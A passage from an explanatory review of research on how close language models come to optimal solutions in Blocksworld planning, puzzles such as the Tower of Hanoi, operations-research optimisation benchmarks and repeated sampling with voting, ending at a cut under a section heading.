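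When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, GPT-5's score fell to 152 puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 231. Gemini's traces show that it still often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved 134 puzzles with random names and 141 with normal ones, so recognition cannot be the main explanation for its success.

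These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot plan by themselves. They are weaker evidence on whether models find optimal solutions, because any valid plan counted as a success. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch, which always works but can take many unnecessary moves.

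### Measuring the gap to the shortest plan

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, by Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, measures this waste. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld puzzles in which a few *target blocks* have to end up in one tower. The prompt listed facts such as "block 34 is on block 3" in random order, so the model had to work out which blocks stood in which tower.

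In the standard puzzles, each tower contains at most one target, and the length of the shortest plan is

C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

where the sum runs over all target blocks b, depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of b, and |T| is the number of targets. Every block that covers a target costs two steps to clear away. Every target after the first costs two more, because the first can stay where it is.

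The paper's example has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan takes

2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 × (2 − 1) = 22 steps

No plan can be shorter than 22 steps, because these ten blocks and block 3 all have to move, and each move takes two steps. A planner that first put every block on the table would have to move 44 blocks and then place block 3, for a total of 90 steps. That plan is valid, but its optimality gap is 309%.

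Bohnet and colleagues built four series of puzzles that get steadily harder:

- **High Towers** has one target among 12 towers, which grow from about ten blocks high to nearly 1,000. (The shortest plans here have an odd number of steps, presumably because they end with the hand holding the target.)
- **Harvest** has one target in every tower, and the number of towers grows from 4 to more than 200.
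- **Interleaved Harvest** has two targets in every tower, and the planner has to alternate between towers to build the goal.
- **Grand Challenge** increases the height, the number of towers and the number of targets together.

In Interleaved Harvest, the shortest plan instead takes two steps for each block above a tower's deeper target and two for the deeper target itself. To achieve this, the planner must put the upper target directly onto the new tower without first leaving it on the table.

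The researchers also rewrote the puzzles as abstract graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. The table became a "root", each tower became a chain of points, and the robot hand became a "transfer node" with room for one point. The four actions became rules for detaching and attaching points at the ends of chains. The puzzle stayed the same, but the prompt no longer mentioned blocks or stacking.

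VAL again checked whether the plans were valid, and the formulas showed how many extra steps they took. The appendix gives these results for the ordinary Blocksworld version:

| Series | Puzzles | Valid plans | Optimal plans | Optimal on every puzzle up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 48 | 13 (27%) | 13 (27%) | 275 steps |
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 (48%) | 16 (48%) | 422 steps |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 (33%) | 9 (21%) | 188 steps |
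| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 (36%) | 5 (10%) | 82 steps |

On the graph version, Gemini solved 14 High Towers puzzles and 14 Grand Challenge puzzles, all optimally. It did not solve exactly the same ones.

### How "near-perfect" and 21% can both be true

Bohnet and colleagues write in their abstract that language models track the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision", but they report that Gemini found optimal solutions to only 21% of Harvest puzzles and 10% of Interleaved Harvest puzzles.

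The 21% for Harvest (9 of 43) and the 10% for Interleaved Harvest (5 of 50) seem to conflict with "near-perfect" mostly because the denominators differ. The percentages count every puzzle in the series, including those for which Gemini found no valid plan, while "near-perfect" describes only the quality of its valid plans. All 29 valid plans in High Towers and Grand Challenge were optimal, which fully justifies the description there. But only 9 of the 14 valid plans in Harvest (64%) and 5 of the 18 in Interleaved Harvest (28%) were optimal.

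The paper's main text is too favourable in places. It describes the successful Harvest plans as strictly optimal, but the appendix includes a valid plan of 456 steps, 70% more than the optimal 268. The text gives a typical overhead of 25–35% for Interleaved Harvest, but the suboptimal plans in the appendix range from 20% to 46%.

The paper also says that about 58% of plans were valid in both series, which does not match its appendix. That share would be 25 valid plans in Harvest and 29 in Interleaved Harvest, but the appendix reports 14 and 18. Counting only the 20 puzzles that the appendix prints for each series doesn't give 58% either. The appendix is more reliable because it lists individual plans.

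Bohnet and colleagues made the puzzles harder until the model failed, so adding more very hard puzzles would lower all of these percentages. They are therefore not general success rates for Blocksworld. The point where failures begin is more informative. Gemini's first failure came after 15 optimally solved puzzles in Grand Challenge and after three in Interleaved Harvest. It was reliable in the sense of the first section, but only within those ranges.

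### What happens when the model fails

In High Towers and Grand Challenge, Gemini's plans were either optimal or invalid at every puzzle size. Between the sizes it always solved and those it always failed, the two outcomes alternated. In Grand Challenge, it failed a puzzle that needs 502 steps, solved the next one, which needs 536, and failed all the rest.

Many of the invalid plans were close to correct. The appendix prints 20 failed High Towers plans, and 10 of them have the optimal number of steps. These 10 must each contain at least one wrong step, but they are no longer than necessary. By contrast, the courier's route in the first section worked but was too long. An invalid plan is easier to deal with, because a checker can catch it without knowing the optimum.

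Bohnet and colleagues also counted the tokens in Gemini's reasoning traces. When the model succeeded, it used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, or roughly 1,000 for the 22-step example and 23,500 for a 500-step plan. Failed attempts tended to have the longest traces. The researchers suggest that the model works through the puzzle step by step and fails when this takes more tokens than it can generate. That may explain failures on the largest puzzles, but not why Gemini failed at a 301-step High Towers puzzle and then solved a 619-step one.

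### The comparison with classical planners

Gemini did better than both classical planners in this study. LAMA solved 7 of the 33 Grand Challenge puzzles and 5 of the 43 Harvest puzzles. The other planner, which guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, solved almost none of the puzzles. Both planners have an exact world model, which specifies the effects of every action, but that did not guarantee the best plan. In a Harvest puzzle with 24 targets, LAMA returned a plan of 284 steps, while Gemini found the optimum of 188.

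However, the planners had only 60 seconds per puzzle, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. The puzzles in the standard series also suit a solver that handles the towers one at a time, because clearing one target never interferes with clearing another. A few lines of code could produce the shortest plan for any Harvest puzzle almost instantly. General planners like LAMA are not given this structure in advance, so they search through a huge number of combinations.

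Gemini's advantage was smaller when the towers did interact. LAMA found optimal plans for the Interleaved Harvest puzzles with 8 and 10 towers, while Gemini's plans were 31% and 25% longer than optimal. The two systems each found five optimal plans in that series, but one of Gemini's had 788 steps, far beyond the point where LAMA stopped finding plans.

Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the target positions makes the optimum easy to calculate, and that puzzles with arbitrary goals remain to be tested. They studied essentially one model, so other models may fail earlier, later or in a different way.

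### Simulating states or following a script

Gemini could have produced its optimal plans in two ways. It could have simulated the puzzle, which requires a world model, by tracking where every block is after each step. Or it could have followed a script, by listing the blocks on top of each target, writing "unstack" and "put-down" for each of them, and then stacking the targets. The script requires only a state representation (the list of blocks in each tower) and a policy for turning that list into actions.

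Bohnet and colleagues lean towards the view that the model simulates the puzzle, because it handled very deep towers that it is unlikely to have seen before, but they concede that it may be repeating a pattern. They also consider whether the network stores the towers as a kind of spatial layout, but testing this would require access to its activations.

The published trace for the 22-step example fits the explanation that the model is following a script at least as well. It lists the seven blocks above block 3 and the three above block 16, then writes out the actions in order. It mentions checking that the plan is "optimized", but shows no comparison with a different plan. This is weak evidence, because Google's interface gives only a summary of the trace and the model may have done more. The steady 47 tokens per step doesn't show which explanation is right either, since writing out a script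 would also take a roughly constant number of tokens per step.

Puzzles are a better test when the simplest script wastes moves. In Interleaved Harvest, a planner that always clears blocks to the table misses the chance to put an upper target straight onto the new tower. The share of valid plans that were optimal fell from 64% in Harvest to 28% in Interleaved Harvest. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the best strategy for separate towers but falls back on a less efficient one when the towers interact.

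In the graph version of Harvest, seven of the nine suboptimal valid plans in the appendix are exactly two steps too long, which is the number of steps it takes to move one block unnecessarily. A script that lifts *every* target, including the first one, which could have stayed where it was, would make this mistake. Comparing the plan with the same plan minus those two steps would have revealed it.

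Either explanation is a problem for the world-model argument within the range where Gemini was reliable. If Gemini simulated the puzzles, it had an adequate world model of them, and premise 3 is false for these puzzles. If it followed a script, it found the best plan without comparing outcomes, like the courier who never goes west or south, and premise 2 is false for them. But a script works only as well as it fits the puzzle, and the results for Interleaved Harvest show how quickly optimality can disappear when the fit is poor.

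### Giving the model the script

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested whether models can follow a procedure they are given. They used four puzzles, including Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

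In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. Checkers can slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour, but never move back. Shojaee and colleagues checked only whether solutions were valid, but in this puzzle every valid solution is also optimal. Each red checker has to pass each blue one, which takes n² jumps, and covering the remaining distance takes 2n slides, so the total is always n² + 2n moves.

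The main tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts per puzzle size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was almost perfect with 5 disks (31 moves), but the models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves). In Checker Jumping, they failed at around four checkers of each colour (24 moves). A model's reasoning traces became shorter as the puzzles approached the size at which it failed, although it had plenty of tokens left.

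Shojaee and colleagues then put a complete solution algorithm in the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes, so a poor choice of strategy is unlikely to explain the failures. Following the Tower of Hanoi algorithm mostly means keeping track of which disk is where, so the failures suggest that these models could not reliably predict the results of moves over a long sequence.

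### Replies and retests

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can never cross the river in a boat for three, so models scored zero on these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version of their paper, but replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

River Crossing with three pairs is a very small puzzle. The formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives only 2⁷ = 128 ways to distribute the people and the boat between the two banks, before the safety rule excludes any. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. If so, familiarity with a puzzle may matter more than its size.

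Another objection in the comment was that models might fail on long answers because small slips add up. Its example was a model that gets each token right with probability 0.9999, which has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first error came early, typically around move 100 of the 1,023 that ten disks require. DeepSeek-R1 also failed at similar puzzle sizes when they turned random sampling off.

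Claude's chance of error per move seems to have grown with the size of the puzzle. Slips accumulating at a fixed rate of 1% per move could explain an early first error, since the first slip would come at about move 100 on average. But the same rate would spoil about a quarter of the 31-move solutions, where Claude was almost perfect.

*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) also attributed the collapse to the experimental set-up, and called it an "agentic gap" instead of a limit on reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools such as code execution because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. That is reasonable for a study of what a network can do alone, but the results are weak evidence about what a model can do when it can write and run a ten-line program for the Tower of Hanoi.

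Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position reached so far. The model still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, so answer length did not fully explain the difficulty. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They rarely broke the rules, but often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

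*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tried to separate reasoning from token limits. It used only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size, and allowed 30,000 tokens, enough for the answers that Shojaee and colleagues reported.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got very different results on River Crossing when they used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which requires up to 200 correct moves. This version can be solved by repeatedly sending two pairs across and having one pair bring the boat back. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where far fewer sequences of crossings are safe.

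The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty by itself. A model can write a very long plan that follows one routine and still fail at a short one that requires search. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) makes a similar point, naming three properties that limit what such models can learn about a puzzle: how fast the solution grows, how many actions are available, and how local the effect of each move is.

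## Routing, scheduling and other optimisation problems

Companies solve optimisation problems every day, for example to route vans, schedule machines or decide how much stock to order. These problems are good tests of optimality because programs called exact solvers can often find the optimum and prove that no solution is better. When a problem is too large for that, a solver can usually still prove a *bound*, a limit on how good any solution can be. The number of candidates also grows too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to list them all. A courier can visit 10 customers in about 3.6 million orders, and 20 customers in about 2.4 quintillion.

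Many of these problems are *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for solving every case of one of them would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. No one has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes exact algorithms, which guarantee the optimum but may take too long on large problems, from heuristics, which find good solutions quickly but without guarantees.

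### An obvious choice that loses

Suppose the courier's van can carry 10 kg. Parcel A weighs 6 kg and pays €13, while parcels B and C each weigh 5 kg and pay €10. Computer scientists call choosing the highest-paying load a knapsack problem. The best load here is B and C, which together weigh exactly 10 kg and earn the courier €20. The obvious approach is to start with the parcel that pays most per kilogram, which is A. That leaves too little capacity for B or C, so the courier earns only €13, an optimality gap of 35%.

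An exact solver would split the problem into cases. With A on board, nothing else fits, so the van can't earn more than €13. Without A, it can't earn more than €20, the total for B and C. So €20 is the optimum, and the solver has proved this without listing all eight combinations. With 50 parcels there are more than a quadrillion combinations, and ruling out whole groups at once makes the problem manageable.

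Bounds often come from relaxing a rule. If the courier could cut parcels up, the best load would be A and four-fifths of B, for €21. No load of whole parcels can earn more, so someone who had found only the €20 load would know it was within 5% of the optimum.

A language model that answers "parcel A" may have represented the problem wrongly, perhaps by misreading a weight. Its search may have missed the option of loading B and C together, or it may have considered both loads and compared them wrongly. Premise 3 of the world-model argument is about predicting the outcome of a choice, which here only means applying the stated rules and adding up the numbers.

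### Asking the model for the answer

The most direct way to use a language model for optimisation is to ask it for a solution. In OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which Chengrun Yang and colleagues published in 2024, the prompt contains earlier solutions with their scores, and the model proposes new ones. A program scores these and adds them to the next prompt. OPRO therefore compares solutions by their actual scores instead of the model's predictions, but the model still has to choose what to try next.

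According to a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, OPRO gets worse beyond about 20 variables. At that size, simple heuristics beat every language model tested on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that OPRO does poorly because it records past solutions but not the reasons for each change. Once the prompt fills up with similar solutions, the model has trouble moving away from them. In their tests, OPRO scored below random search at dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the divide. In their alternative, the language model first designs a set of tools for the problem. During the search it chooses a strategy, such as repairing a broken rule or making a large change to escape a dead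 end, and the tools then alter the solution.

Training works better than prompting. In *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 7 billion weights on seven NP-hard problems, including delivery routing and machine scheduling. Specialised solvers supplied optimal or nearly optimal solutions, and the model learned to produce these directly from a description of the problem, without a reasoning trace. The prompt contained hints, such as each city's two nearest neighbours.

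After this first stage, the model often broke rules by a small margin, for example by loading slightly more than a vehicle could carry, so its solutions looked very much like the optimum but were not allowed. Jiang and colleagues corrected this with reinforcement learning, using a reward that rose with the number of rules obeyed and fell with the optimality gap. The final average gaps ranged from 1.03% to 8.20% across the seven problems. For comparison, they cite an average gap of 133% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on round trips through 50 cities.

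This solver is a policy as defined in the first section, since it turns a problem into a solution without writing out any alternatives. (Jiang and colleagues also sampled several answers and kept the best, a method the next section covers.) The solver's results suggest that premise 2 is too strong for *good* solutions. They are weaker evidence about optimal ones, because an average gap of even 1% means the model still misses the optimum on some problems.

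### How often leading models find the optimum

Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026), in *ConstraintBench*, tested general-purpose models without a solver or any feedback. Their benchmark has 20 tasks in each of 10 areas, such as bin packing, shift scheduling and vehicle routing. Each model had one attempt per task. A program checked every rule and recalculated the objective, and an answer counted as optimal if it was within 0.1% of the optimum that the commercial solver Gurobi had proved. Rearranging their results gives the following shares of the 200 tasks:

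| Model | Broke a rule or gave no usable answer | Feasible but not optimal | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 35.0% | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 43.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 27.5% | 21.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.5% | 38.0% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 49.5% | 42.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.5% | 36.0% | 8.5% |

Tso and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is feasibility rather than optimality. This fits the Claude and Gemini models, but GPT-5.2 returned more suboptimal solutions than infeasible ones, and GPT-5.2-pro returned almost equal numbers of each. Feasible solutions averaged 89–96% of the optimum's quality. However, Tso and colleagues point out that once a solution is feasible, getting within 5 or 10% of the optimum is often easy, and closing the remaining gap is much harder.

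Results also varied widely between areas. The six models found the optimum 57% of the time when choosing how many units of each product to make. In crew assignment, where many rules interact, only one of 120 answers was feasible. In vehicle routing, GPT-5.2 found feasible routes for 80% of the tasks but optimal routes for none.

If a model's answer is feasible but suboptimal, the model handled the rules well enough to satisfy them, so it probably failed at searching for solutions or comparing them. An infeasible answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have misread a rule or may have understood it but applied it incorrectly. Tso and colleagues found that models often misunderstood rules about durations. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these models were unreliable optimisers in early 2026, but not that they lacked an adequate world model.

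Later models have improved, but they still score lower on harder problems. In *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026), where any solution that satisfies the rules counts as correct, GPT-5.5 scored 87.6% on the easier set of problems and 66.9% on the harder one.

### The best answer to the wrong problem

The alternative is to leave the search to a solver. The language model reads the description and writes the problem in a formal language, which for the van would be:

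maximise 13a + 10b + 10c, subject to 6a + 5b + 5c ≤ 10, where a, b and c are each 0 or 1

The solver then finds the best values of a, b and c and proves that they are optimal. Suppose the description also includes a rule that B, which is food, and C, which is bleach, must not travel together. The best load is then parcel A alone, for €13. If the language model leaves this rule out, the solver will return B and C for €20, with a proof that no better load exists. The proof is correct for the problem the solver received, but nothing in the output shows that a rule is missing.

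In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 190 retail planning problems in which a company has to decide how much of each product to order. Products expire, warehouses fill up, and in some problems customers accept a substitute when an item is out of stock. Each model wrote a program describing each problem to Gurobi. Lian and colleagues also wrote their own formulation of each problem, and generally counted a model's program as correct if its optimal cost was within 0.01% of theirs.

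With DeepSeek-V3.2, 91.1% of the programs ran and returned a solution that was feasible by the program's own rules, but only 0.5% (one problem out of 190) were correct. With Claude Opus 4.6, 72.1% returned a feasible solution and 22.6% were correct, so about two-thirds of its working programs gave a wrong answer without any error message. Accepting costs within 1% of the correct value raised the shares of correct programs to only 3.7% and 26.8%, so rounding doesn't explain most of the wrong answers.

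These failures bear directly on premise 3, because the formal problem includes a world model. For a product that expires, the reference formulation contains this equation:

stock next week with k weeks left = stock this week with k + 1 weeks left − this week's sales of that stock

The formulation that a language model writes for Gurobi predicts the next state from the current state and the company's actions. Lian and colleagues report that language models frequently reverse the direction of ageing. In pilot tests, four leading models also reversed the direction of substitution about 35% of the time, letting the wrong product stand in for the other. Gurobi then searches and compares correctly, but it uses the language model's false predictions.

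The low scores need two qualifications. First, Lian and colleagues deliberately left equations, boundary conditions and edge cases out of the prompts to test whether a model could work them out from a business description. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from reasonable readings that differ from theirs, for example about whether a unit that expires this week also incurs a storage charge. Second, the problems are unusually intricate. Claude Opus 4.6 got 70.4% and 66.0% right on two other sets of optimisation problems with the same kind of simple prompt. For each correct answer, it had written an adequate formal model of the situation from a description in words, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models lack such models in principle.

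### Catching a wrong formulation

ReLoop is also a method for reducing these errors. It asks the language model to work in stages, from understanding the problem to checking the code, and then tests how the finished program behaves. If the tests cut the van's capacity to almost nothing and the program still reports €20, the capacity rule is probably missing. With ReLoop, all of Claude's programs ran, but only 31.1% were correct. All of that gain came from the staged prompt. The behavioural tests helped more on simpler problems, where errors tended to be a single missing rule.

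*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) identifies a flaw in such tests. ReLoop's tests check whether the result changes by more than a chosen threshold, but many numbers in a correct formulation can change without affecting the optimum. For example, if the van could carry 100 kg, reducing its capacity somewhat would not lower earnings. When Li and Hai rebuilt the test, it flagged 54.9% of correct formulations as faulty.

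Li and Hai replaced it with tests that a correct formulation cannot fail. For example, a larger van can never reduce the best possible earnings, so a program must contain an error if its optimal earnings fall when the van gets larger. These tests raised no false alarms and caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error. They also proved that tests of this type cannot catch some errors, such as a missing rule that makes no difference in any of the cases tried.

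*ORSMT* (2026) found the opposite fault in ReLoop's check, which passed 1,090 of 1,109 programs that wrongly allowed extra solutions. *SAC-Opt* reconstructs what the code represents, compares this with the original description and corrects the parts that differ. It raised accuracy by 7.7% on average across seven datasets. Users don't yet have good reason to trust a formulation just because it passed one of these checks.

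### Who should do the searching

A language model can also write its own search program instead of calling a solver. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 100 problems, 42 of which asked for an optimum and the rest for any valid solution. For each problem, the model wrote one program that had to handle many cases of different sizes, which tests reliability better than a single case does. There were 4,577 cases across the 100 problems.

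The models wrote programs in three ways: a complete algorithm in ordinary Python, a formulation in Python for the solver OR-Tools, and a formulation for the same solver in MiniZinc, a specialised modelling language. Each program had 256 seconds per case. The table shows the share of all cases solved correctly, with the share of returned answers that were correct in brackets:

| Model | Own algorithm | OR-Tools through Python | OR-Tools through MiniZinc |
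|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4% (81.2%) | 70.2% (89.3%) | 52.2% (92.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% (85.6%) | 71.6% (87.8%) | 54.4% (92.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1% (60.9%) | 43.9% (83.9%) | 30.0% (88.8%) |

Every model did best with OR-Tools through Python. MiniZinc uses the same solver, so its lower totals probably reflect how well the models write MiniZinc code. Most of the unsolved cases ran out of time. Feasible but suboptimal answers came almost entirely from the models' own algorithms, because OR-Tools normally either proves the optimum or runs out of time.

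When a solver-based program returned a wrong answer, it had usually allowed something the rules forbid. Wang and colleagues examined 750 of the 837 such cases from the Python version and traced every one to a mistranslation of the problem. Most often (38%), the model had dropped one or two rules from a long description. Another 36% came from unclear output formats, which may be partly due to the task descriptions.

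In 16% of the cases, the model formulated a familiar problem instead of the one it was given. One task was about a buyer who has to collect a list of goods and may skip some markets. The model's program required a visit to every market, as in the better-known travelling salesman problem. As with the plausible answers described in the first section, the model wrote the likeliest formulation rather than the right one.

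Wang and colleagues then asked the models to make their programs faster. The programs typically ran only 3–12% faster. The results of the two stronger models changed little, but DeepSeek's accuracy with OR-Tools through Python fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. Sometimes the program contained an unproved limit on how good a solution could be. If such a limit excludes the optimum, the solver will report the best remaining solution as proven optimal. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models should formulate problems and leave the search to solvers. They note that this advice may not apply to systems that evolve algorithms over many rounds of testing, which a later section describes.

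### Adding preferences

*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) combined language models with a solver for problems in which some rules are only preferences. It used a formalism called MaxSAT, in which hard rules must hold, each preference has a weight, and the solver minimises the total weight of the preferences it breaks. The study included 25 problems of each of three types: scheduling jobs, choosing the largest set of points in a network with no two linked, and covering a list of items with the cheapest collection of sets. Each problem had one version without preferences and three with different preferences, for 300 tasks in total.

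An answer counted only if it was feasible and optimal. When GPT-5.5 answered directly, it solved none of the scheduling or network tasks and 29% of the covering tasks. When it first planned an encoding and then wrote a program for the MaxSAT solver, it solved 56% of the scheduling tasks, 51% of the network tasks and 82% of the covering tasks. Planning first also helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it often made weaker models worse, with Qwen3-Coder's scheduling score dropping from 22% to 4%.

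The scores of zero probably understate what GPT-5.5 can do. Tso and colleagues found that the older GPT-5.2-pro solved 70% of their job-shop scheduling tasks optimally without a solver, and one of the tasks GPT-5.5 failed has only six jobs and eight time slots. The prompt, the answer format or the amount of reasoning the model did may explain much of the difference. Comparing versions of the same problem is more informative. On the network problems, GPT-5.5 with the solver scored 96% without preferences, but 72%, 28% and 8% with the three kinds of preference. The solver minimises whatever penalty it receives, so most of this drop must come from how the model wrote the preferences down.

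The six-job example also shows how easily a small error can slip through. The task asks for the lowest total penalty and, if several schedules tie, for the one that comes first in lexicographic order, the numerical version of alphabetical order. Orvalho and colleagues present this solver-assisted schedule as optimal:

- job 3 at time 1, job 5 at 2, job 4 at 3, job 0 at 4, job 2 at 5 and job 1 at 6.

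The first schedule has the lowest possible penalty. But running jobs 5, 0, 3, 4, 2 and 1 in that order from time 0 has the same penalty and starts job 0 at time 1 instead of 4, so this second schedule should win the tie. Their check compares only penalties, so it accepts the first schedule.

### The effect of wording

According to Wang and colleagues, *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Alex Duchnowski, Ellie Pavlick and Alexander Koller, 2025) shows that language models do systematically worse when a problem is written in everyday language, or leaves some rules implicit, than when they get an equivalent formal version. The van problem would thus tend to be harder as a story about parcels than as the formula above, although both have the same eight combinations and the same optimum.

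Rewording a problem doesn't change the possible solutions or their values. If it changes a model's score, the likely cause is how the model turns the description into a representation of the problem. Familiar wording may also prompt the model to use a method it knows, which would affect the search. In either case, a poor score on one wording doesn't show that the model cannot predict or compare outcomes. It does count against reliability, since users describe problems in their own words. In the planning puzzles in the previous section, replacing familiar names with random strings similarly lowered the scores of even the strongest models.

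### Errors in the answer keys

Researchers can only tell whether a solution is optimal if they know the optimum, but Peran and colleagues report that the answer keys of common optimisation benchmarks contain errors in 15–54% of problems. The highest figure is for IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems based on real industrial cases.

A faulty answer key can raise or lower a score, although Peran and colleagues call the published scores on these benchmarks "optimistic upper bounds". If the key is wrong, a correct formulation fails, and a wrong formulation can also pass by luck. For example, if the van's rules included "carry at most two parcels" and the model left that out, the optimum would still be €20. Peran and colleagues cite a finding that a model can reach the correct optimal value with only half the required rules. Comparing answers with even a perfect key would not catch any error that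 leaves the optimal value unchanged. In Li and Hai's tests, their method caught 40.4% of these errors.

The 54% figure is also hard to reconcile with the scores. If 54 of IndustryOR's 100 answer keys gave the wrong final value, a perfect system would normally score about 46%, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.0% in Lian and colleagues' tests. Perhaps many of the errors don't affect the final value, or Lian and colleagues used a corrected copy (Li and Hai mention that another team corrected IndustryOR before using it). Models may also have learned some of the wrong answers from their training data. Until this is resolved, small score differences on such benchmarks are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

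Tso and colleagues say that ConstraintBench avoids the problem because Gurobi computed every answer. But a language model generated the tasks, and Gurobi's proof applies only to the formal version of each task, which the prompt may not match. In facility location, where a company decides which warehouses to open, GPT-5.2-pro gave a feasible answer to all 20 tasks, but no model found an optimum for any of them. The tasks may be hard, but the same pattern would appear if the formal version included a cost that the prompts left out or described differently.

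## Choosing one answer from many samples

When Tso and colleagues gave each model a single attempt at an optimisation problem, a wrong answer could have meant either that the model was unable to produce the optimum or that it might have produced it on another attempt. Researchers can distinguish these cases by drawing many answers to the same problem and checking whether any are correct. They also check whether someone without the answer key could have picked out a correct answer.

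### Coverage, voting and best-of-n

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one of several sampled answers is correct. With n samples per problem, researchers call it pass@n. If a model answers a particular problem correctly with probability p, and the samples are independent, the chance that n of them include a correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Selection* means choosing one answer to return. In *majority voting*, which many papers call self-consistency, a program returns the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the samples agree on it. In *best-of-n*, a verifier scores every answer and the program returns the highest-scoring one.

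Suppose someone asks a model how many blocks the courier's shortest route takes. The model answers "six", which is correct, with probability 0.3. It answers "eight", the length of the popular main-road route, with probability 0.4. The rest of the time it gives scattered answers that hardly ever repeat. If the program breaks ties at random, the chances are:

| Samples | At least one is correct | The vote is correct |
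|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

Taking ten samples helps the vote a little, because scattered answers then rarely win. With more samples, the vote becomes increasingly certain to settle on "eight". Voting reliably finds the *plausible* answer, in the sense used in the first section, but it is not convergent reasoning because it counts answers without evaluating them.

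### Coverage rises while selection levels off

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, first measured this pattern on a large scale. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models, on tasks including school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark) and competition mathematics (MATH). On MATH, the smaller model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000.

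They tried three ways of selecting an answer: majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range of sample counts, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

High coverage can overstate what a model can do. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every possible text some probability would reach 100% with unlimited samples. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000, and lucky guesses may explain part of that increase. To see whether the Llama model was guessing, the researchers read 105 of its reasoning traces that led to correct answers on GSM8K, and over 90% followed valid steps. Most of these correct samples were therefore real solutions, and a verifier able to follow the reasoning would have had valid steps to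 check.

The results were much better when a program could select the answer. SWE-bench Lite is a set of real faults in published software, and repairs are graded with unit tests (small programs that check how code behaves). DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time repaired 43% with one attempt. However, the program selected repairs using the same tests that grade the benchmark, which someone repairing a new fault would not usually have.

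### The limit on voting

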